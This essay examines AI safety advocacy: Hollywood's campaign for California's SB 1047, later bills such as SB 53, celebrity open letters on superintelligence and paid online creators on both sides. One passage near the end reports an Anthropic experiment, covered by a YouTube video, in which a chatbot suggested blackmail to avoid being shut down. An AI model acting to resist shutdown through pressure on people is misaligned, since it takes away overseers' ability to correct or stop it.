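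The companies have advantages that don't appear in lobbying disclosures either. Their executives can often speak to the president directly. Scribner reports that in September 2026 Trump assured Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI wouldn't take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

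## The Hollywood campaign for California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it with help from the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. More than 125 people from film, television and music urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, while most of the AI industry urged him not to. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

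### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Variety noted that no such model existed yet. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered comparable damage caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

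The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, ensure it could be shut down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a dangerous incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

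Developers could choose their own safeguards but could face penalties if those failed. Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power for a model that then helped someone make a biological weapon that killed thousands. The attorney general could sue, and a court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety plan with its competitors'. The penalty could reach $20 million (10% of the computing bill) for a first violation and $60 million (30%) for a later one, plus damages. But the harm wouldn't count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere.

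### Wiener and the three sponsors

According to *The New York Times*, Wiener got the idea for the bill after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. A rationalist blogger who supported the bill traces it partly to an acquaintance who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart.

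In both stories, people worried about AI persuaded Wiener, but that doesn't make him an effective altruist. He represents San Francisco, the centre of the AI industry, so he would probably have written some AI bill without them. The salons and the sponsors better explain why his bill focused on catastrophes rather than, say, discrimination or jobs. Wiener said the bill drew heavily on Joe Biden's executive order, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. RAND staff helped to draft that order, so their work may have influenced the bill indirectly.

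In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means they help draft and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener's office lists three sponsors for SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and their links to effective altruism differ considerably.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. The center is tied to effective altruism through grants from Open Philanthropy, though Hendrycks has since become a critic of the movement. During the fight over SB 1047, he gave up his shares in an AI company after opponents called them a conflict of interest. The shares were reportedly worth about $20 million.

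Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, came to the coalition from the AI ethics camp. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, after reading that a court algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending by black defendants as by white ones. She and her friends campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have put similar algorithms into the bail system, according to an interview in Encode's *In the News*. By 2023 Encode had about 900 members in 30 countries and was turning towards catastrophic risks. A documented grant from an effective altruist donor would give it a financial tie to the movement as well.

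Economic Security California Action, also best described as a coalition partner, is a progressive group that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI. It contributed the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The three groups had evidently combined two sets of policy goals in one bill.

### The companies and the legislature

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters opposing the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned harder. Opponents predicted that AI companies would leave California, that China would overtake the US, and that the bill would ruin open-source AI, in which developers release models for anyone to copy and change. Wiener partly addressed the open-source complaint by amending the bill so that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.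 He also pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away.

In R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), opponents from across the political spectrum made the more basic objection that the bill should have dealt with people who misuse models instead of regulating how companies develop them. Supporters replied that a terrorist will ignore the rules, whereas a developer can take precautions in advance. The supporters have the better argument when it comes to weapons that could kill thousands, because punishing the terrorist afterwards would be too late.

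Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk (who owned an AI company), and more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it.

Anthropic objected to an early version of the bill but later, after Wiener made changes, wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", in a letter that the campaign site quotes under *What people are saying*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called other companies' threats to leave the state "just theater".

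Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought the bill, which mostly contradicts some opponents' charge that it was regulatory capture by large AI companies. All three would have been well placed to benefit from capture. The charge fits Anthropic a little better because it won amendments before giving its support. But Anthropic expected the bill to apply to its own models, and a start-up would have been exempt unless it spent more than $100 million on a model.

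The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it in August, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28. The Senate approved the final text 30–9 the next day. Published tallies differ by a vote. The actors' union had taken no position before these votes.

### From the union's letter to the artists' letter

SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, has about 160,000 members. On 9 September its Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill. According to Variety, Gusman cited fake pornographic images of the union's members and called SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting them and the public. Nothing in SB 1047 dealt with fake images, but The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* reports that the letter also covered the bill's rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons.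 The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps to elect progressive women, sent letters of their own.

The sponsors then asked creators and influencers to post short videos calling on Newsom to sign. They made the request on *Help spread the word!*, a page of the campaign's website, and offered talking points, a draft script and comments on the finished video. By 24 September at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Mark Ruffalo, Alyssa Milano, Sean Astin and Piper Perabo were among those who made videos or wrote posts. It is unknown whether any of them used a script. The sponsors made their offer publicly and under their own names, but someone who saw only a video wouldn't have known about it.

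In mid-September, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters and signed two bills that the union wanted much more than SB 1047. They cover digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent and the other protects performers who have died. The same week, Newsom told a technology conference that SB 1047 might have a "chilling effect" on open-source AI. Some of SB 1047's celebrity supporters suspected that he had signed the replica bills so that he could veto theirs with less backlash.

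The artists published their letter on 24 September, under the name "Artists for Safe AI". They thanked Newsom for the replica laws but wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". "We voted for you," they added, saying they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". The letter had more than 125 signatories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). By the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors claimed the support of more than 180 artists.

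Encode appears to have done much of the recruiting. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, says in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Encode recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members. Encode already knew Gordon-Levitt, who had signed its earlier call for AI safeguards by 2030. Revanur also wrote an article for the bill with Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor on the union's national board. The Center for AI Safety helped with publicity. The sponsors' joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), offered interviews with Ruffalo and four union leaders through a contact at the center.

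The artists may still have written the letter themselves. A person in touch with them told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote it. The source was anonymous and probably wanted the bill to pass, and nobody has publicly named the author. But the claim is compatible with Ball's, since an organiser can collect signatures for a letter that someone else wrote.

### How many signatories had a link to effective altruism

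The Los Angeles Times, Variety, The Verge and GovTech's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* together name 27 of the signatories. The table sorts them by their strongest documented link to effective altruism.

| Link | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Declared adherent | None documented |
| Funding tie | None documented |
| Personal tie | Joseph Gordon-Levitt |
| Coalition partner (union leaders) | Sean Astin, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, Fran Drescher, Joely Fisher, Rosie O'Donnell |
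| Coalition partner (others) | J.J. Abrams, Mahershala Ali, Judd Apatow, Alec Baldwin, Connie Britton, Jessica Chastain, Don Cheadle, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Rian Johnson, Adam McKay, Debra Messing, Alyssa Milano, Pedro Pascal, Ron Perlman, Rob Reiner, Shonda Rhimes, Mark Ruffalo, Diane Warren, Ramy Youssef |

Gordon-Levitt is the only one of the 27 with a documented tie to effective altruism, through his marriage to Tasha McCauley and his appearance at EA Global. Some of the bill's supporters call him a long-time effective altruist, but the label is theirs. McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people ignoring a deadly threat from space. AI safety advocates like to cite it as a metaphor for their own situation, but that doesn't tie McKay to effective altruism.

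Reporters tend to name the most famous signatories, so some of the other hundred or so may have links that nobody has looked for. A count like this can also understate one person's importance, because a well-connected actor could persuade dozens of colleagues to sign. Even so, it is normal in politics to sign a letter because you trust a friend or like the bill, as those colleagues would have done.

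Many of the signatories have a documented tie to Newsom. Hamill, Milano, Rhimes and Abrams backed him in the 2021 recall election. Abrams gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Fonda had worked with him against oil drilling. If someone chose these people deliberately, it was probably for their standing with the governor.

### Why Hollywood backed the bill

SAG-AFTRA ignored the bill for seven months, then backed it in the few weeks when only Newsom's opinion mattered and the sponsors were looking for people he might listen to. The union's contacts with AI safety groups help explain the timing. Without the sponsors, it might never have noticed the bill. It was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, fake images and copyright, and had never before backed an AI bill that didn't directly concern its industry.

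The actors' strike of 2023 had left many people in Hollywood willing to listen to the bill's sponsors. The strike lasted 118 days, and the use of AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending it. The studios eventually agreed to get performers' informed consent before making digital replicas and to pay for using them. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, told Variety that its support for SB 1047 "really stems from" having experienced one of AI's dangers first-hand. George, who had helped to negotiate the AI terms, called actors "the canaries in the coal mine".

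Besides the strike, the most likely reasons for SAG-AFTRA's involvement are its leaders' views and an approach from the campaign. The strike can't be the whole explanation, because the Writers Guild of America also struck in 2023, partly over AI, but according to Variety the other Hollywood unions stayed out of the fight over SB 1047. Narrow self-interest doesn't explain it either. By 24 September Newsom had already signed the replica bills, and SB 1047 offered actors nothing more on replicas, yet the union's president, chief negotiator and 12 national board members signed the letter.

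The artists' most common theme was distrust of technology companies. McKay called on Newsom to show that he "won't cave to Big Tech", and Ruffalo asked for "a modicum of oversight" before any harm occurred. Several technology billionaires had recently moved to the right, while most Hollywood stars supported Kamala Harris for president, which made it easier to see the bill's opponents as political enemies. However, Musk, the most famous of those billionaires, also supported the bill. General distrust would also explain support for almost any AI bill, and California legislators passed more than 40 AI bills that year.

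The most plausible account combines all three. The strike and dislike of Silicon Valley made actors willing to support a bill like SB 1047, and the sponsors' campaign brought the bill to their attention. Effective altruist money helped pay for part of that campaign through the Center for AI Safety, but actors didn't have to change their minds about AI to support the bill.

### Whether the actors understood it

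Ball thought the alliance was cynical. In his view, the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, and some dismissed it altogether. He believed they supported SB 1047 because they disliked AI and would back anything that hurt it.

The comedian Adam Conover is the best evidence that someone could support SB 1047 while rejecting the danger that worries many effective altruists most. In his video supporting the bill, he dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. That is a coherent reason to want companies to test their models under SB 1047, which also covered cyberattacks and weapons that people might make with AI's help.

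The person in touch with the celebrities answered this sort of criticism by telling The Verge that many had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular provisions. Astin, the *Lord of the Rings* actor, offers better evidence than an anonymous ally's claim. He had recently earned a master's degree in public administration, and he sent Newsom a detailed letter arguing that no other bill regulated the largest models and the computer clusters behind them. Ball gives no names or numbers, so it is unclear whether Conover or Astin was more typical.

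It is also unclear how much the signatories' expertise should matter. Newsom could get technical advice from Hinton or Google, while the actors could tell him that some of his prominent supporters cared about the bill. Their ignorance would be a problem if they had claimed to be experts, but their letter relied on the warnings of AI company employees for the technical case.

Ball's deeper worry was that the AI safety movement would turn into a general anti-technology cause if it allied itself with unions and other critics of AI. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also dealt with actors' and unions' concerns. Ball urged the movement to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

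### The polls and the veto

Both sides claimed public support. The sponsors cited 77% support among California voters, and Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. According to a *Guardian* article that Encode republished, groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted the surveys showing strong support. Opponents published their own poll, with a question that described the bill in alarming terms.

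The fairest poll came in September, when a pollster sympathetic to the bill worked with an opponent on the wording. It found 62% of Californians in favour and 25% against. The 15-point gap between this result and the sponsors' figure suggests how much the wording mattered. A comfortable majority still supported the bill, although few respondents can have known much about it beyond what the pollster told them.

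In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size and ignored how people used them. He said it would impose strict rules on large models even when they did something trivial, but none on smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security".

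Newsom was right that a small model trained on biology could be dangerous. But most of the bill's opponents demanded that the state leave small developers alone, and covering them would have made the bill even less popular with the industry. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that Newsom should have raised his objections while the legislature could still amend it.

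Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 of 80 members in the Assembly. The bill had won 48 votes there, six too few, and overrides are extremely rare in California.

### What the letter changed

The artists almost certainly did not change Newsom's decision. He had expressed doubts about the bill a week before they published their letter, and he didn't mention them in his veto message. Perhaps they made the choice harder for him. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was an unusual bill whose fate could depend on "who the last person on the call was". But its opponents could also call on old friends of his, including the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him keep his job in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill.

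The letter brought the bill publicity, but the bill was already famous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes Newsom as saying, before the letter appeared, that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". Wiener credited people "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" with finding their voice, though he was thanking his allies and wasn't a neutral judge.

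After the veto, Wiener said the bill's failure would be a win in the long run if it led to real policy, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). In the same article, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, regretted that California had lost a chance to spur Congress to act. Wiener soon got a weaker bill passed in California, but Congress still hasn't passed a law like SB 1047.

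### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that experts would help him develop better rules. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 was the first American law to deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers must publish whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the bill sets no standard for how well they must do it and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The largest fine is $1 million. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, joined by the Center for AI Safety on SB 1047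 and the Secure AI Project on SB 53.

SB 53 is close to what Ball had recommended, a smaller bill built around transparency and whistleblower protections. Newsom probably signed it because it required much less of AI companies, although the experts he had appointed also gave him a reason to act. SB 1047 may have helped by making SB 53 look moderate. SB 1047's requirement for independent audits partly returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for auditing AI systems.

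Hollywood seems to have had little to do with SB 53, and no artists' letter on the scale of the 2024 one appeared. SAG-AFTRA went back to its members' immediate interests, and in 2025 it sponsored AB 412, a bill to make AI developers list the copyrighted works they had used for training. That October, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reported that the union had thanked Newsom for another law protecting performers' likenesses. Astin, who had pleaded with Newsom to sign SB 1047, was by then the union's president and joined in the praise. If SB 1047's sponsors had converted the union to their cause, it would probably have campaigned just as visibly for SB 53.

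New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who, like Wiener, later ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Encode campaigned for this bill as well, comparing its safety rules to seat belts, which let people drive fast without being reckless. Entertainers don't appear to have played any notable part.

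## Celebrity open letters, films and paid creators

The 2024 artists' letter asked one governor to sign a bill, but AI safety groups have since used famous people mainly to reach the public. They have also started paying for online videos. This is a change for the movement, whose donors spent the past decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many insiders thought policy papers and private meetings mattered more than public opinion. Some also feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, from about 2024, on the field's big mistakes. Their main complaints were that the field was too theoretical and too insular.

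### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement signed by an unusually mixed group. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it.

The institute's 2023 letter had asked only for a six-month pause. According to O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, no major company paused, and Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. The new statement asks for much more and has no end date. It is short, which makes it easier to sign, but it doesn't explain how a regulator would recognise superintelligence in development, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure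 public support. SB 1047 answered questions like these, and its opponents attacked every answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the statement while describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", which is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition".

The table draws on O'Brien, TheWrap and the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

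| Background | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Entertainment | Kate Bush, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Grimes, Daniel Kwan, will.i.am |
| Science and economics | Daron Acemoglu, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Frank Wilczek |
| The American right | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Government and the military | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Mary Robinson |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore |
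| Business and royalty | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan |

Signatories could oppose superintelligence for different reasons. The preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Moore, an evangelical leader, called building such machines immoral as well as dangerous. Fry, the British actor, objected to creating a power that people could neither understand nor control. Gordon-Levitt was mostly thinking of products that already exist, and asked whether AI really needed to "groom our kids" and "make zillions of dollars serving ads". In a video about the statement, he asked why companies couldn't build separate tools for curing diseases and for national security, and answered that a single product that does everything will make more money. An entertainer who signed therefore probably supports the demand, but may not believe that AI could kill everyone.

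According to O'Brien, the institute included Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, also wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers, though he didn't expect them to sign. Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei didn't sign, but the petition quoted their past warnings as evidence. Nobody appears to have explained publicly how the institute approached the entertainers. Gordon-Levitt had been campaigning on AI for more than a year, so he may have needed little persuading.

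The famous names attracted attention. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press opens with Harry and Meghan and mentions the scientists Bengio and Hinton much later. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total on its website had reached 134,015 by June 2026. The actors and musicians probably weren't essential to this, since a letter that united a prince, Bannon and several Nobel laureates would have made the news without them.

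### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute next tried to build an alliance of organisations. It held a meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people arriving at a Marriott hotel without knowing who else was coming. Church leaders sat beside trade unionists, and progressive organisers beside MAGA commentators. The participants who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them.

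Nobody from the AI industry was there. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other AI events. In 2017 the institute had taken the opposite approach, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the principles from its conference at Asilomar in California.

The declaration, published on 4 March, contains 33 principles. One repeats the superintelligence statement's demand almost word for word. Others would require off-switches on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Several concern children, including a ban on exploiting their emotional attachment to chatbots. At least 94% of the people at the meeting approved each principle. The guest list partly explains that figure, though it included people who agree on little else.

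The institute held several drafting workshops before the final version, rather than simply handing its guests a text to sign, according to its announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the draft after months of conversations with Tegmark. She, at least, seems to have already agreed with the institute, since she told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

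SAG-AFTRA and other organisations endorsed the declaration at its launch. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond SB 1047, but also for rights over personal data and labels for AI content, which matter directly to performers. Three weeks later, Kornick (2026) reported in *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'* that the union had also welcomed the Trump administration's AI policy framework. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had complained to Nguyen that the same administration wanted to keep AI companies "unrestrained".

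On the day the union praised Trump's framework, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labour summit that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He was then negotiating a new contract with the studios. SAG-AFTRA appears willing to support anyone, of either party, who offers to protect performers, as is a union's job. It is a coalition partner of the AI safety groups on this declaration but has not adopted their philosophy.

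Another labour group, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, qualified its support in a statement attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and their five headings, then added eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence.

The list has since grown to 908 people and 313 organisations. It initially had no one from the AI industry, but the newer names include Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division.

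Aguirre called the declaration a guide for "a powerful and growing movement of ordinary Americans", but the people who wrote it were mostly leaders of organisations, brought together by his institute. This isn't astroturfing, because the institute put its own name on the project. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended the meeting, was more careful than Aguirre. He told the others that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that the most anyone could do was inspire one.

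### The Creators Coalition on AI

On 16 December 2025 Gordon-Levitt announced the Creators Coalition on AI, founded by 18 people from film, television and other media. The actor Natasha Lyonne and Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, are among its best-known supporters. More than 500 actors, writers, directors, producers, executives and crew members had signed up by its launch, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI*.

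The coalition has four priorities:

- companies should be open about the creative work they use to train AI, ask for consent and pay for it;
- the industry should protect jobs and plan for those that will change;
- there should be safeguards against misuse and deepfakes;
- people should remain the authors of creative work.

It calls itself an advisory body and wants to set common standards for the industry. Gordon-Levitt also mentioned public pressure, lawsuits and eventually legislation.

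Its founders say they object to how AI companies do business, not to AI itself, and Lyonne had already co-founded a studio that makes films with AI. The dispute was becoming complicated even within Hollywood, because Disney had just agreed to license its characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company.

The coalition shares supporters with AI safety groups, since Gordon-Levitt and Kwan both signed the superintelligence statement, but nobody has documented any shared funding or staff. Gordon-Levitt is the coalition's only well-documented personal tie to effective altruism. The coalition's priorities are close to what SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild had been demanding since their 2023 strikes, so actors and writers would very likely have organised over AI even if effective altruism had never existed.

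### Films and who controls them

A film can reach people who would never read an open letter, but its makers don't always control its message. The Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell made *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short drama about swarms of killer drones, themselves, so they controlled what it said. 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers charity, has similar control over its YouTube channel, AI in Context.

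*The AI Doc*, a documentary that Focus Features released in 2026, is a more conventional film. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, and Kwan was one of the producers. Its trailer features Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade and had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The film also includes people who run AI companies. Little public information exists about its full list of backers or whether any of them could demand changes. Ladish's appearance doesn't settle either question, because filmmakers covering AI risk would want to interview people like him whoever was paying.

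Gordon-Levitt is making a thriller that focuses heavily on AI. In October 2025 TheWrap reported that Rachel McAdams would star, and that Gordon-Levitt had written the script with Kieran Fitzgerald from a story the two devised with Lyonne. They were keeping the plot secret, so it is unclear how he will address the worry he raised on the EA Global panel that such films can trivialise the danger.

### Paying online creators

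In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups were recruiting and sponsoring people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science programme, that drew 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

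The Future of Life Institute's "digital media accelerator" had funded 30 projects by then. Its application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, trains creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society.

None of this shows what an individual creator earned. The Frame Fellowship's rule covers the subject of the videos but not the creator's opinion, so fellows have a good deal of freedom. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women. Still, creators who hope for more funding have a reason to please their funders, much as researchers do.

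The funders defend the payments as public education. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. Green said he wanted to expose his viewers to a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Despite ControlAI's sponsorship, he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly".

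A blogger at fromjason.xyz notes that Green's videos draw on Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, and sees warnings of extinction as an attempt at regulatory capture that would kill open-source AI. ControlAI is a poor example, since the ban on superintelligence it wants would stop Anthropic from building what Anthropic is trying to build. But the blogger is right that a viewer who hears the same warning from three organisations may overestimate how independent they are.

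Competing for viewers can also distort the science, because headlines rarely include a study's qualifications. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel *Species*, told the Frame fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's acceptable options, and the behaviour hadn't appeared in real use.

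The same commentary describes the most troubling offer to a creator. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a lot of money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the firm had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look, and that she refused. The firm wouldn't name its client, so her account is not evidence against ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or any other named group. If her account is accurate, somebody was trying to pass off a paid script as an independent scientist's opinion, which is as deceptive as astroturfing.

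The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, is a borderline case. It had a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. One advertisement featured a mother talking about her child's suicide. People First, the public relations firm that runs the campaign's creator programme, sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Paying a teacher to appear in an advertisement is ordinary marketing. It would become astroturfing if she hid the payment and posted the same message as her own spontaneous opinion, but there is no public evidence that the campaign asked anyone to do that.

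### The industry's influencers

AI companies' allies use the same methods. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, would advertise in favour of federal rather than state regulation. According to 虎嗅网, Build American AI has paid creators $5,000 each for optimistic posts.

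The most detailed investigation is Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026. It found more than 80 influencers on X who, over more than a year, had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry. Some attacked "AI doomers", some defended chip sales to China, and others called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Only three were cautious about AI.

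The evidence comes from the influencers' links. They sent readers through a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many ended at pages whose addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers per click or sign-up, as the source of the visit. This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't show who hired the firm. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. For most of the others, Model Republic had to infer the client from who benefited, and it didn't establish that Nvidia paid for anything. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry, so it had a motive to look harder at the industry's side.

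| Payer | Position | Reported payment | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI safety | Fees not public | Sponsored videos on popular channels |
| Future of Life Institute's accelerator | AI safety | $100,000 a month planned | Content about AI safety |
| Protect What's Human | AI safety | Up to $8 million for the whole campaign | Advertisements and creators |
| Build American AI | Industry | $5,000 per creator's post | Optimism about AI |
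| Urban Legend's clients | Mostly pro-industry | Per click or sign-up | Links to particular articles |

On present evidence, the AI safety groups have been more open. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discuss their programmes with reporters, while most of the posts that Model Republic found didn't mention a sponsor. This might change if someone examined the safety groups' links as thoroughly.

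Payments to creators are hard to trace through public records. The Miami Herald reports that some agencies that pay political influencers, including for posts about AI legislation, scarcely appear in federal election filings. One creator who had worked with Tom Steyer's campaign told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that clearer transparency laws were needed so that people like him "aren't confused". A simple improvement would be to require a visible label on every paid post about legislation or candidates, whichever side paid for it.

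### Evidence on public opinion

Counting views is much easier than showing that anyone changed their mind. In a national poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark's summary, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", overstates this result, because some of the other 95% may have been undecided or wanted only mild rules. The poll also can't measure the celebrities' effect on opinion, because the institute conducted it before the statement came out.

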